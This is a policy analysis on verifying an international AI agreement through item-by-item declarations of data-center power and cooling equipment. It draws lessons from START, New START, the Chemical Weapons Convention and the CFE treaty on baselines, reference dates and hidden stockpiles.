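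| Class of equipment | Rough total | Sites within a 1% error | Accuracy needed to detect one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| World data center capacity | 68–100 GW | 4–6 | 0.16–0.23% |
| US data center capacity, 2026 | 29–77 GW | 2–5 | 0.2–0.5% |
| Chinese data center capacity, 2026 | 17–27 GW | 1–2 | 0.6–0.9% |
| US transformers | 2,200–3,800 GVA | 134–232 | 0.004–0.007% |
| Chinese transformers | 4,400–9,500 GVA | 268–579 | 0.002–0.004% |
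| Chillers in all buildings, world | 150–220 million tons | 41–59 | 0.02% |
| Chillers in data centers, world | 15–22 million tons | 4–6 | 0.17–0.25% |
| Large coolant distribution units, world | 10,700 | 1.3 | 0.8% |

Even if a verifier could separate data-center chillers from the rest, the example site would be no easier to detect in a chiller count than in the power totals, and harder if it used outdoor coolers for most of its heat. Large coolant distribution units are easier to account for because there are far fewer of them, although a site can operate without them. In a country with a tenth of the world's units, the example site would have nearly 8 percent of the national total, and an estimate would not need to be especially accurate to reveal a gap of that size.

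Measuring every data center more carefully would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centers of 100 MW each and inspectors measure each one to within 20 percent. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the typical error in the total is 20 MW × √1,000, or about 630 MW, which is still equal to four example sites. Errors that affect every measurement in the same direction, such as a wrong load factor, do not cancel. Using the same method every year would make changes easier to see, but the first year's total would already include any stockpile bought before the agreement.

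The total also changes quickly. Additions of 16 GW a year are about 300 MW a week, or two example sites. Goldman Sachs expects that as much as 52 GW could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard, or 1 GW a week. Two parties that counted their equipment a few weeks apart could disagree by several sites' worth even if both counted correctly.

National totals cannot rule out a stockpile of equipment for one site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, because they would have to be accurate to within a fraction of a percent. An agreement would need lists that record the location, owner and serial number of each piece of equipment above a size threshold. Inspectors could then look for a particular transformer at its listed location.

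There is no public list of this equipment, or even a complete one of the buildings that might hold it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that no single public database covers all data centers, and that commercial and government directories vary in accuracy and completeness. It also says that a large building in satellite images with trucks and loading areas, but no visible power or cooling equipment, is probably a warehouse. Analysts looking for data centers would pass over such a building, but a party would be likely to keep a stockpile there. A list of the equipment would have to cover warehouses and suppliers' yards as well as data centers, and name both the owner of the equipment and the company storing it.

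## How START and the Chemical Weapons Convention declared existing holdings

Arms control treaties have used item-by-item lists for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their long-range nuclear weapons under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, and the United States and Russia did the same under its successor, New START, from 2011. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare both their own weapons and the activities of private chemical companies. Transformers resemble missiles in some ways and industrial chemicals in others, so the drafters of an AI agreement can borrow from all three treaties.

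### What the first START lists contained

START's database was a memorandum attached to the treaty. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes the memorandum's lists of missiles, launchers, heavy bombers, support equipment and related facilities. The parties sorted these by category and then by base or other location. They also gave technical details of each type, which inspectors could check by measuring an example. The lists included some facilities that inspectors had no right to visit.

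The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged their first START data before they signed the treaty. The figures described their forces on 1 September 1990, a date they chose late that year so that each would have time to study the other's numbers. They also agreed that listing an item did not mean the other side accepted the entry, unless the text said so. Either could therefore still dispute a figure later. An equipment declaration would need the same rule, because no government could check thousands of entries before signing.

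The first START lists showed that the Soviet Union had 37 fixed test launchers when the treaty would allow only 25, so it had to destroy 12 before the treaty entered into force. The lists also mistakenly swapped the American names of two Soviet bomber types. They still included another 12 launchers that the Soviet Union had already eliminated, because the parties had fixed the data at an earlier date.

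New START used a similar database, which *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains in detail. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The higher limit was meant to stop a party from storing launchers and bombers and then quickly deploying them. The treaty did not limit stored missiles, but each party had to report how many it had and where they were. An AI agreement could likewise require parties to declare stored transformers without limiting how many they own.

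Counting rules can make an honest declaration misleading. Under START, each missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that the last START data, from July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed US warheads when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. For transformers, the safest figure to declare is the capacity on the manufacturer's nameplate, because an estimate of the computing a transformer could support would depend on assumptions about chips that would soon be out of date.

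### How the parties kept the lists current

A unique identifier is a serial number that belongs to one item and never changes. START required unique identifiers only for land-based missiles that could travel by road or rail. New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Each party could mark its weapons however it liked, and the United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers. If a missile was in a canister, the party repeated the number on the outside so that inspectors could read it without opening the canister. Transformers already have serial numbers on their nameplates, and an owner could repeat them on shipping crates.

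The parties then reported changes as they happened. Under START's *Protocol on Notifications*, a party that lost a missile in an accident had to report the circumstances and the approximate location. Each party also had to report a missile's move between facilities within 48 hours of completion, and announce a new factory for listed missiles at least 90 days before the first missile left it. New START required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side could watch by satellite. It also limited journeys between declared facilities to 30 days, so a party could not call a missile "in transit" indefinitely.

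| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| First full data after entry into force | Within 30 days | Within 45 days |
| Full updates | Every six months | Every six months |
| Most individual changes | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile land-based missiles | All listed missiles and heavy bombers |
| First inspections of the data | From day 45 | From day 60 |

Both treaties also had rules for when an item first counted. Under New START, a new missile became subject to the treaty when it left the factory, and a new silo when workers first installed and closed its door. In *START 1 Treaty*, the text of the earlier agreement, a launch canister that leaves the factory with a missile inside counts as full until someone launches or removes the missile. Under an AI agreement, a transformer could similarly count from the day it leaves the factory, and an unopened crate labelled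 as switchgear could count as switchgear.

### How inspectors tested the first declarations

START entered into force in December 1994, by which time Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors could check the first data between 45 and 165 days after that date. In practice, the 120-day period began on 1 March 1995, about six weeks after the earliest date allowed.

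Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the US On-Site Inspection Agency described the START inspection plan in a US Department of Defense briefing, DoD (1995). American teams would visit 65 sites in the four former Soviet countries, and teams from those countries would visit 36 in the United States. He called this a "100 percent inventory" and compared it to establishing the balance in a checkbook before recording deposits and withdrawals. Inspectors would name the next site only after arriving in the country, which then had nine hours to get them there.

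After this period, inspections under START became spot checks. Each party could make 15 visits a year, with no more than two at any one facility, to confirm updated data or look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, up to eight of them at places such as storage sites, repair facilities and test ranges. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* gives a partial-year count of 14 inspections by the United States and 12 by Russia in the treaty's second year.

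Inspectors could also confirm that a declared site held no undeclared missiles, but they had much less power to look elsewhere. START's inspections for secret missile assembly applied only to facilities on an agreed list, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence for the rest of the other's territory. At factory gates, inspectors kept continuous watch and counted mobile missiles as they came out. These methods worked fairly well for missiles, which few factories could make and which needed specialised bases, whereas a transformer can be stored in almost any large warehouse.

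### New START's expiry

New START is no longer a working example. Both parties met its limits by the February 2018 deadline and extended it for five years in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear forces.

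*(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded that week (Lewis and Stein, 2026), mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September, Russia's government was still complaining that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the Russian, Chinese and American leaders agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but a statement of that kind does not restore the exchange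 of data.

A list loses value once updates stop. A list of installed transformers would go out of date more slowly than a list of mobile missiles, because an installed transformer usually stays in place for decades. A list of stored equipment would go out of date much faster than one of installed transformers, and stored equipment matters most for detecting a stockpile.

### Weapons declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

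The Convention gives a state 30 days after it joins to declare its chemical weapons. The declaration must include the location of each storage site, the total quantity of each chemical, and a detailed inventory. The state must also declare any factory, open or closed, that has made chemical weapons since 1 January 1946.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires a state to declare chemical weapons that it has sent or received since 1 January 1946, if the amount exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. The state must name the other country, the date and, as precisely as possible, the weapons' present location. If its records from before 1970 are incomplete, it can submit what it has and explain what is missing. States must also declare transfers since 1946 of equipment for making chemical weapons. The details required for weapons transfers would also suit a declaration of past transformer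 purchases.

The Convention covers some items that are harmless by themselves. *Order of destruction*, part of one of its annexes, sorts declared weapons into three categories. The third contains empty munitions and devices, along with equipment specifically designed for use with chemical weapons. An empty shell is like a transformer without a data center, since neither does anything without the other parts. But because equipment must be "specifically designed" for chemical weapons, ordinary pumps and trucks are excluded. A similar definition would exclude almost all transformers and chillers, though it might include large coolant distribution units.

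Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, visit storage sites promptly after a state declares them. They confirm the identity and quantity of the chemicals, count the munitions, and may attach seals or markers so that later teams can see whether anything has moved. Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

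### Declarations for industrial chemicals

Many chemicals that can be used to make weapons also have ordinary uses. The Convention defines a toxic chemical or its ingredients as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Industry therefore follows separate rules, which become less strict as the civilian use of a chemical increases.

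| Class of chemical | Example | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard agent | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | More than 200 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |

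A few Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds (1 kg or 100 kg) because they are themselves highly toxic. Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin, has far stricter rules because its chemicals have almost no civilian uses. States report every year, and their first declarations of Schedule 2 plants also had to cover the previous three years.

The inspection threshold is higher than the declaration threshold, so the OPCW receives information about many sites without having to visit them all. It carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, when roughly 5,000 industrial sites were open to inspection. At that rate, a typical site would be inspected about once every 20 years, although the OPCW visits riskier sites more often.

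But these industry rules don't require a company to declare Schedule 2 chemicals that it only stores for peaceful purposes. It must declare them only if it produces, processes or consumes them. If an AI agreement copied these rules, a yard full of unused transformers would be exempt too, so its equipment declaration has to cover storage explicitly.

Industry declarations can also take longer than a treaty allows. The United States was due to submit its own by the end of May 1997 but did not submit them in full until 2000. It first had to pass a law and write regulations that required companies to report. A government can count its own missiles without new legislation, but to list privately owned transformers it would need the legal power to demand the information, preferably before the agreement entered into force.

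### What Libya and Syria left out

Libya joined the Convention in February 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent the following month. It also declared about 1,400 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. OPCW inspectors checked the declared sites and watched Libya begin to destroy the weapons. Nobody publicly identified a hidden stock during the next seven years.

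In November 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons that his government had not declared. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012 at a depot in Ruwagha, in the Libyan desert. It included several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, among them 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs. Libya finished destroying the munitions in early 2014. The hidden agent was well under a tenth of Libya's total of just over 26 tonnes, so the original declaration had been mostly accurate by weight. An equipment declaration could be far more accurate than that and still omit a stockpile large enough for the example site.

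Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, under heavy international pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. The OPCW found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration and set up a special team in 2014 to investigate them. Over the following decade Syria amended its declaration about 20 times, including an early amendment that added a facility for making the poison ricin.

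The team compared Syria's statements with documents, interviews and samples from declared sites. Some samples contained traces of chemicals that did not match the activities Syria had declared there. By the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The OPCW said the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

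The new Syrian government invited the OPCW back, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025, including some that the old government had never declared. That year, the OPCW said it had more than 100 further sites to investigate for possible involvement in chemical weapons work. Inspectors also had to contend with unexploded munitions and with sites damaged by bombing or looting.

The outside world learned of Libya's depot at Ruwagha because a new government chose to report it. Inspections of the country's declared sites had not revealed it. In Syria, inspectors knew within months that something was wrong because the details did not fit together, but they could not establish the full truth while the government was obstructing them. Detailed declarations are therefore valuable even when they are false. A party that must give serial numbers, delivery dates and locations for thousands of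 items has many more chances to contradict itself than one that gives only a national total.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of START and New START. An earlier international system that concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and governments strengthened it after learning how close Iraq had come to a nuclear weapon. Baker also finds that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one, which is an argument for starting with an imperfect equipment declaration, as long as the agreement makes the declaration easy to expand.

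### Transformers compared with missiles and chemicals

START could require detail because it covered so few objects, nearly all of them held by militaries. New START limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers. If US data centers have 29 to 77 GW of capacity and use 3 MVA transformers, they contain roughly 10,000 to 27,000 transformers, not counting spares. Most transformers are outside data centers and belong to utilities, factories and landlords with no connection to AI.

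The number of sites may be a bigger problem than the number of objects. START's inspectors could visit every inspectable declared site in 120 days because the two sides together had only 101. No inspectorate could visit every American substation, factory and supplier's yard in that time. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which covered tens of thousands of tanks and other weapons, also allowed 120 days for checking but limited the number of inspections.

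A missile's purpose is also clear from its design, but a 3 MVA transformer in a hospital is identical to one in a data center. A list of such transformers therefore provides little information about AI unless it includes each one's use. Transformers are much more like thiodiglycol or phosgene than like missiles, so the Convention's thresholds, which depend on how much civilian use an item has, suit them well.

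Transformers are physically easier to track than chemicals. A transformer keeps its nameplate for decades, and a large one is difficult to move without cranes and special vehicles, whereas a tonne of phosgene has no serial number and a plant may use it up within hours. The best model therefore combines serial numbers, locations and change reports from START with thresholds and national reporting authorities from the Convention.

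Secrecy is a concern for all three. A full list of large transformers would help anyone who wanted to attack a power grid. New START let the parties publish their overall totals, but kept coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams confidential unless both agreed to release them. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Governments might accept a similar arrangement for substations, though private owners would probably want assurance that competitors could not see their orders.

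### Which equipment a declaration would cover

The thresholds in the specimen below are based on the example site of 100,000 H100s. Except for the two classes that must be listed everywhere, they let an owner hold no more than about a tenth of that site's needs uninstalled (in storage or on order) without listing each item.

| Item class | Smallest unit covered | When the owner must list each unit |
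|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 20 MVA | Always |
| Smaller transformers | 1 MVA | Uninstalled total of 15 MVA or more |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | One section above 1,000 volts | 40 or more uninstalled sections |
| Low-voltage switchboards | 1,200 amperes | Five or more uninstalled switchboards |
| Chillers, dry coolers and fluid coolers | 100 tons | Uninstalled total of 1,000 tons or more |
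| Coolant distribution units and cooling racks | 50 kW | Always |

Data centers would list all equipment above the minimum sizes, whether installed or not. Other owners would report smaller equipment already in use only as a total for each site, and only if the site had at least 20 MVA of transformers. A hospital using four 3 MVA transformers would report nothing because they total only 12 MVA, but a supplier with five 3 MVA transformers in a yard would list each one because they are not yet in use.

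The limit of 1,200 amperes is about what a 1 MVA transformer delivers at 480 volts. The cooling threshold is low because a modern site might need chillers for only a quarter of its heat, or about 9,000 tons of cooling. Large transformers and coolant distribution units need to be listed wherever they are, the transformers because they are slow to replace and the coolant distribution units because they have few other uses.

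A register of large transformers would be long but manageable. If large transformers make up half of the estimated US fleet of 2,200 to 3,800 GVA and average 100 MVA each, the United States would have about 11,000 to 19,000 entries. Utilities could copy most of these from their own registers.

Owners can avoid a reporting threshold by splitting their holdings. A party could keep four 3 MVA transformers in one company's name without listing them, but not five. To hide the 55 that the example site needs, it would have to divide them among at least 14 owners. This would be harder if companies under common control had to add their holdings together, and if anyone who stores equipment had to report on everything at that location, whoever owns it. The party would then need 14 separate storage places as well as 14 apparently unrelated owners. A determined government could still arrange this, but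 more people would have to know about it.

The thresholds would also need regular revision as chips become more efficient.

### A specimen declaration

The two entries below are invented. The first is a utility's spare and the second is part of an order for a new data center.

| Field | Stored transformer | Transformer on order |
|---|---|---|
| Item class | Large transformer | Smaller transformer |
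| Manufacturer and serial number | Maker A, 104-7731 | Maker B, serial number to follow; order 5520, unit 3 of 12 |
| Capacity | 100 MVA | 3 MVA |
| Voltages and frequency | 138,000 to 34,500 volts, 60 hertz | 34,500 to 480 volts, 60 hertz |
| Owner and parent company | Utility C; no parent | Developer D; owned by Company E |
| Company holding it | Warehouse operator F | Maker B |
| Location | Coordinates to the nearest second; bay 4 | Factory address |
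| Status | Stored since March 2025 | On order; delivery due October 2027 |
| Order date | June 2022 | December 2026 |
| Intended site | Spare for three named substations | Declared data center 0417 |
| Date needed | On failure of a listed transformer | January 2028 |
| Last change | None | Delivery moved from August 2027 |

Declarations of stockpiled equipment need to give precise locations. START recorded most coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude and used seconds only to separate similar sites that were close together, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU*. A second of latitude is about 31 meters. A minute is almost 2 km, which is precise enough for a missile base but could cover every warehouse in an industrial park.

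The intended site is the most important field for detecting a stockpile. "None" should be an acceptable answer, because suppliers hold unsold stock and projects fail. If owners had to name a site, many would invent one. The other parties could ask about any entry with no intended site, particularly if it still had none after two years. For a spare, a utility could name the group of substations it protects.

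An order has no serial number until the manufacturer assigns one. New START had one standard mark for information that existed but would come later, and another for fields that did not apply. An equipment form should do the same, so that a blank always means someone forgot to fill it in. A list published by the US State Department shows that START also had standard formats for different kinds of notification. Three formats would cover most equipment changes, one each for new items, moves or changes of owner, and corrections.

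The first declaration could have two stages. Governments, data center operators and manufacturers would report within 45 days of entry into force, as under New START, because they hold the most relevant equipment and orders. Utilities, suppliers and other owners would have 180 days. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives parties 120 days to register their chip clusters, which are fewer than the pieces of electrical and cooling equipment and have fewer kinds of owner. After the first declaration, owners would report changes to uninstalled equipment and large transformers within five days, and parties would update everything else every six months.

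With thousands of private owners, the first declaration is certain to contain honest mistakes, and a party that expects punishment for every one will be slow to admit them. The register should keep each earlier version, with the date of and reason for each change. This would help inspectors distinguish a supplier that finds two forgotten transformers from a government that adds another warehouse each time they ask a question. For the first year, an agreement could treat a correction as part of the original declaration if the party volunteers it before another party raises the matter.

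## Choosing the date from which holdings count

A party that wants to hide a stockpile will leave it out of its declaration, and other parties can contradict that declaration only with records of earlier purchases. The reference date determines how far back those records have to go. The closest precedent is a 1990 treaty on tanks and artillery, which did not restrict what governments did before signing.

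### The weapons that went east of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Negotiations began in Vienna on 9 March 1989, according to the *CFE Treaty* (1990), and 22 governments signed on 19 November 1990. These governments had to destroy or convert most of their weapons above the limits, but weapons east of the Urals did not count.

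Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 weapons east of the Urals. It gave a breakdown seven months later in its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

| | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved between January 1989 and signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| Given to military units in the east | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 | 20,800 |
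| Put in storage | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 | 29,500 |
| Used for replacement and repair | None | None | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Later promised for destruction or conversion | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 |

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) gives three reasons why the Soviet Union moved the weapons: it was cutting its forces, it had agreed to withdraw from several Eastern European countries, and its military wanted to avoid destroying them. In December 1988, before the talks began, Mikhail Gorbachev announced cuts of 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces. The Soviet Union then moved far more than that, especially artillery, so the announced cuts explain only part of the move.

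*Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, a chapter from a history of the treaty, describes the move as legal because no government had yet signed. But the move greatly reduced what the treaty achieved. US officials had expected the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 pieces of equipment, and the signed treaty required it to eliminate only about 23,000.

The governments exchanged figures on their forces the day before they signed. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks in the treaty area, half the 41,580 it had in July 1988. American officials at first suspected that the declaration left out 20,000 to 40,000 weapons of all kinds, although the Soviet foreign minister had listed many of the transfers in a letter five weeks earlier. By January 1991, US intelligence had lowered its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 to 3,000. Critical additional views published by the Senate Foreign Relations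 Committee (1991) still put the discrepancy at 18,000 and said there was conclusive evidence for about 4,000. Other governments could at least compare the declaration with earlier Soviet figures, but no earlier figures exist for transformers.

The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Inspections and Verification*, each country had to accept inspections equal to 20 percent of its declared units and sites in the first 120 days. The number of Soviet units and sites declared fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, partly because some units had given up all their treaty weapons, so the quota fell from about 300 inspections to fewer than 200. NATO had wanted to base quotas on land area and the amount of equipment. An AI agreement could base a minimum number of inspections on something a party can't easily hide or move, such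 as its electricity generating capacity.

Some weapons stayed in Europe, but the Soviet Union reassigned them to naval and missile forces and argued that the treaty did not apply to those forces. The other governments disagreed, and the United States held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval weapons. If an AI agreement covered only the equipment of data center operators, a party could keep its spare transformers out of the count by transferring them to a utility or its army.

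### What the Soviet promise achieved

Also in June 1991, the Soviet Union promised that by the end of 1995 it would destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons east of the Urals, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the others in complete sets for military formations and, once the treaty took effect, to tell the other governments where the stored weapons were. NATO could check the destruction only by satellite, according to *Reduction Years*, another chapter of the same history.

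Russia took over the promise, then announced six weeks before the deadline that it could not afford to keep it. It had destroyed only 4,458 of the 14,500 weapons, according to figures in the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow to Violate Another Arms Control Deadline*. General Dmitri Kharchenko told the other governments that the remaining weapons posed no threat because weather and neglect had ruined them.

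The governments accepted a new deadline of 2000 and later let Russia temporarily substitute up to 2,300 armored vehicles for tanks. Russia finished destroying the tanks in June 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. NATO recovered part of what it had lost, but the process took 12 years and covered fewer than half of the weapons.

The Senate committee concluded that the only practical alternative would have been to negotiate faster. Five days before the signing, however, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (1990) had urged the United States not to sign unless the Soviet Union agreed to destroy everything it had withdrawn since the talks began in March 1989. NATO signed without that condition, but in 1991 the Soviet Union, under pressure, was able to report on nearly two years of past transfers, going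 back to January 1989.

### Refrigerants bought before a quota

Companies also buy ahead of restrictions. Many air conditioners and refrigerators use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. In April 2014, the European Union adopted a regulation limiting HFC sales from January 2015, which gave importers more than eight months to prepare.

HFC imports were just over 90 percent higher in 2014 than in 2013, and the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) attributes much of the increase to stockpiling. Imports reached 122,781 tonnes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU*, a short news item. The increase was about 58,000 tonnes, or nearly 11 months of imports at the 2013 rate. The stockpile was probably smaller than that, because European production fell and exports rose in the same year. Even so, many in the industry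 blamed it for keeping prices from rising as predicted.

Imports of all fluorinated gases fell by 40 percent in 2015, as the Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* reports, but were still about 14 percent above their 2013 level. The rush in 2014 was easy to see because companies had been reporting their imports since 2007. Companies did not get larger quotas by importing more, because the EU had based quotas on sales from 2009 to 2012.

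A rush to buy transformers would be harder to see than the rush to buy gas. Importers can get more gas within months, so their purchases bunched in a single year. Transformers take longer to arrive, so deliveries would be spread over several years in a market that is already growing quickly.

### One transformer under seven rules

The CFE talks began 20 months before the treaty was signed, and the treaty took effect 20 months after signature. Suppose an AI agreement follows the same timetable. A party orders a 100 MVA transformer 18 months before signature and receives it 12 months after, a 30-month wait that is close to the US average. The party then leaves the transformer out of its baseline declaration.

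The table shows whether the manufacturer's records would reveal the omission, assuming that the records have not been falsified and that inspectors can see them once the agreement is in force.

| Rule | Records needed | Cost to honest buyers | Result for the hidden transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from entry into force | Later orders and deliveries | Low, because owners can prepare | Missed, because it arrived eight months earlier |
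| Count from signature | Deliveries since signature | Low, because owners know the date | Found from the delivery |
| Count from the start of talks | Orders and deliveries over 20 months before signature | Moderate, because owners must look up old purchases | Found from the order and the delivery |
| Count from five years before signature | Manufacturers' and dealers' past sales, and customs records | High if every buyer must report, moderate if sellers do | Found from the order and the delivery |
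| Freeze purchases during talks | Order books from the first day of talks | Very high, because ordinary projects stop | Found if the freeze covers orders, missed if it covers only deliveries |
| Declare undelivered orders at signature | Manufacturers' order books | Moderate, because orders reveal business plans | Found 18 months into its wait |
| Allow late declarations without penalty | The owner's correction and proof of purchase | Very low | Found only if the party volunteers it |

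The date of entry into force is the easiest to defend legally, but a party may be able to influence it. The CFE treaty was due to enter into force ten days after the last signatory ratified it. Under a similar rule, a party waiting for transformers could delay its own ratification until they arrived.

**Signature.** Governments can agree to exchange data at signature even if the rest of the treaty has to wait for ratification, as they did for the CFE treaty in a separate protocol. An agreement that counts holdings from signature should cover equipment ordered or delivered after that date. If it covered only new orders, it would not cover the example transformer. A party that expected the signing could still buy equipment with shorter lead times and receive it before that date.

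Counting holdings from **the start of talks** covers purchases that a party makes because it is negotiating. But governments can disagree about when talks started. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries began discussing a new forum in early 1987, agreed on its mandate in January 1989 and opened formal negotiations that March. An agreement should therefore give a calendar date.

The date could be set several years before signature. If a party starts buying a year before talks that last 20 months, its purchases begin 32 months before signature. A five-year rule would cover those purchases with more than two years of margin, as well as nearly all large coolant distribution units. Accounting for older transformers would still depend on the baseline declaration and utilities' own registers.

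*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting sales records for chips. Such records are useful but incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 78 percent of AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Transformer records would probably have bigger gaps, although inspectors could see private records that Epoch AI could not.

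The amount of paperwork depends on who has to report. US replacements and data centers account for an estimated 86 to 148 GVA of transformer deliveries a year, or 430 to 740 GVA over five years. If half were in 100 MVA units and half in 3 MVA units, that would be roughly 2,000 to 4,000 large transformers and 70,000 to 120,000 smaller ones. Owners would already have to list the large ones. Manufacturers and dealers could submit sales records for the smaller ones, so that hospitals and factories would not have to search for old invoices.

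A complete freeze on purchases during talks would stop utilities from replacing failed transformers and developers from finishing data centers, so governments are unlikely to accept it. A narrower version would let purchases continue but require a named site for each large order. This would burden buyers much less, but suppliers and utilities would need an exception for stock and spares. Either version would have to last until the agreement entered into force, because otherwise unrestricted deliveries could resume as soon as governments signed.

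### Orders that have not arrived

The CFE treaty exempted weapons that were still being manufactured. Copying that exemption would leave a large gap in an equipment agreement because buyers wait so long for transformers. The size of the gap is roughly

order backlog = yearly deliveries × average lead time in years.

If half of the 86 to 148 GVA delivered each year has a lead time of 128 weeks and the other half 46 weeks, the US backlog is about 140 to 250 GVA. The example site needs 164 MVA, so the backlog is more than 800 times as large.

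The date on which a party declares its undelivered orders also affects what the declaration covers. The example transformer is still on order at signature and is delivered 12 months later. If the agreement enters into force 20 months after signature, a list of orders undelivered on that date would omit the transformer. If ratification took only ten months, the list would include it.

Equipment can also be in transit when the count takes place. The acting director of the CIA told the Senate committee that some Soviet weapons did not reach their destinations east of the Urals until about a month after the signing. For transformers, the manufacturer and the buyer should both report each order under the same order number until the buyer confirms delivery. If only one reports it, other parties have a reason to ask why.

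A buyer may also reserve a production slot without specifying a transformer, or sell its place in the queue. For example, a utility could place an ordinary order before the reference date and transfer it to the owner of a hidden site afterwards. The rule should therefore cover paid reservations and changes of buyer.

### Late declarations without a penalty

The CFE treaty gave governments 90 days after signing to correct their figures, which is a precedent for letting owners correct their declarations without penalty. In that period, the United States questioned the Soviet Union about roughly 1,000 aircraft it thought were missing, and US negotiator James Woolsey testified that the Soviet Union added between 100 and 200. An amnesty lets parties correct some errors, but it can't make them report equipment they are determined to keep secret.

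Governments could encourage honest reporting by paying for it. The draft AI treaty suggests that governments buy chips from their owners or offer inducements, such as cheap electricity, to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. A similar program for transformers might recover much of its cost, because utilities already need transformers. A party that had stockpiled equipment and changed its mind could sell it to a utility and report the sale.

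An amnesty also needs an end date, or a party could keep its stockpile hidden until inspectors came close to finding it. The amnesty should excuse only the failure to report equipment, not any prohibited AI work done with it.

### Combining the rules

No single date covers everything, but several of the rules work well together. Parties could declare everything they hold or have on order when they sign, and manufacturers could supply sales records for the previous five years. Parties would then update their declarations when the agreement enters into force and have a year to correct mistakes. A party that omitted the example transformer would have to explain both the order and the delivery.

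Every owner should report what it held on the same date, even if some have longer to submit the information. If governments reported their holdings as of day 45 and utilities as of day 180, a government could lend its transformers to a utility before day 45 and take them back before day 180, and neither would have to list them in its first declaration. The draft AI treaty similarly warns that staged deadlines give states more opportunities to hide chips.

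### Reporting past purchases without punishing them

A duty to report past purchases does not make those purchases illegal. Owners may object that an early reference date is retroactive because it imposes new duties on them for equipment they bought legally, and legal systems generally avoid punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time. But an owner would break the rule only by refusing to report or by giving false information after the duty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires states to report certain transfers going back to 1946.

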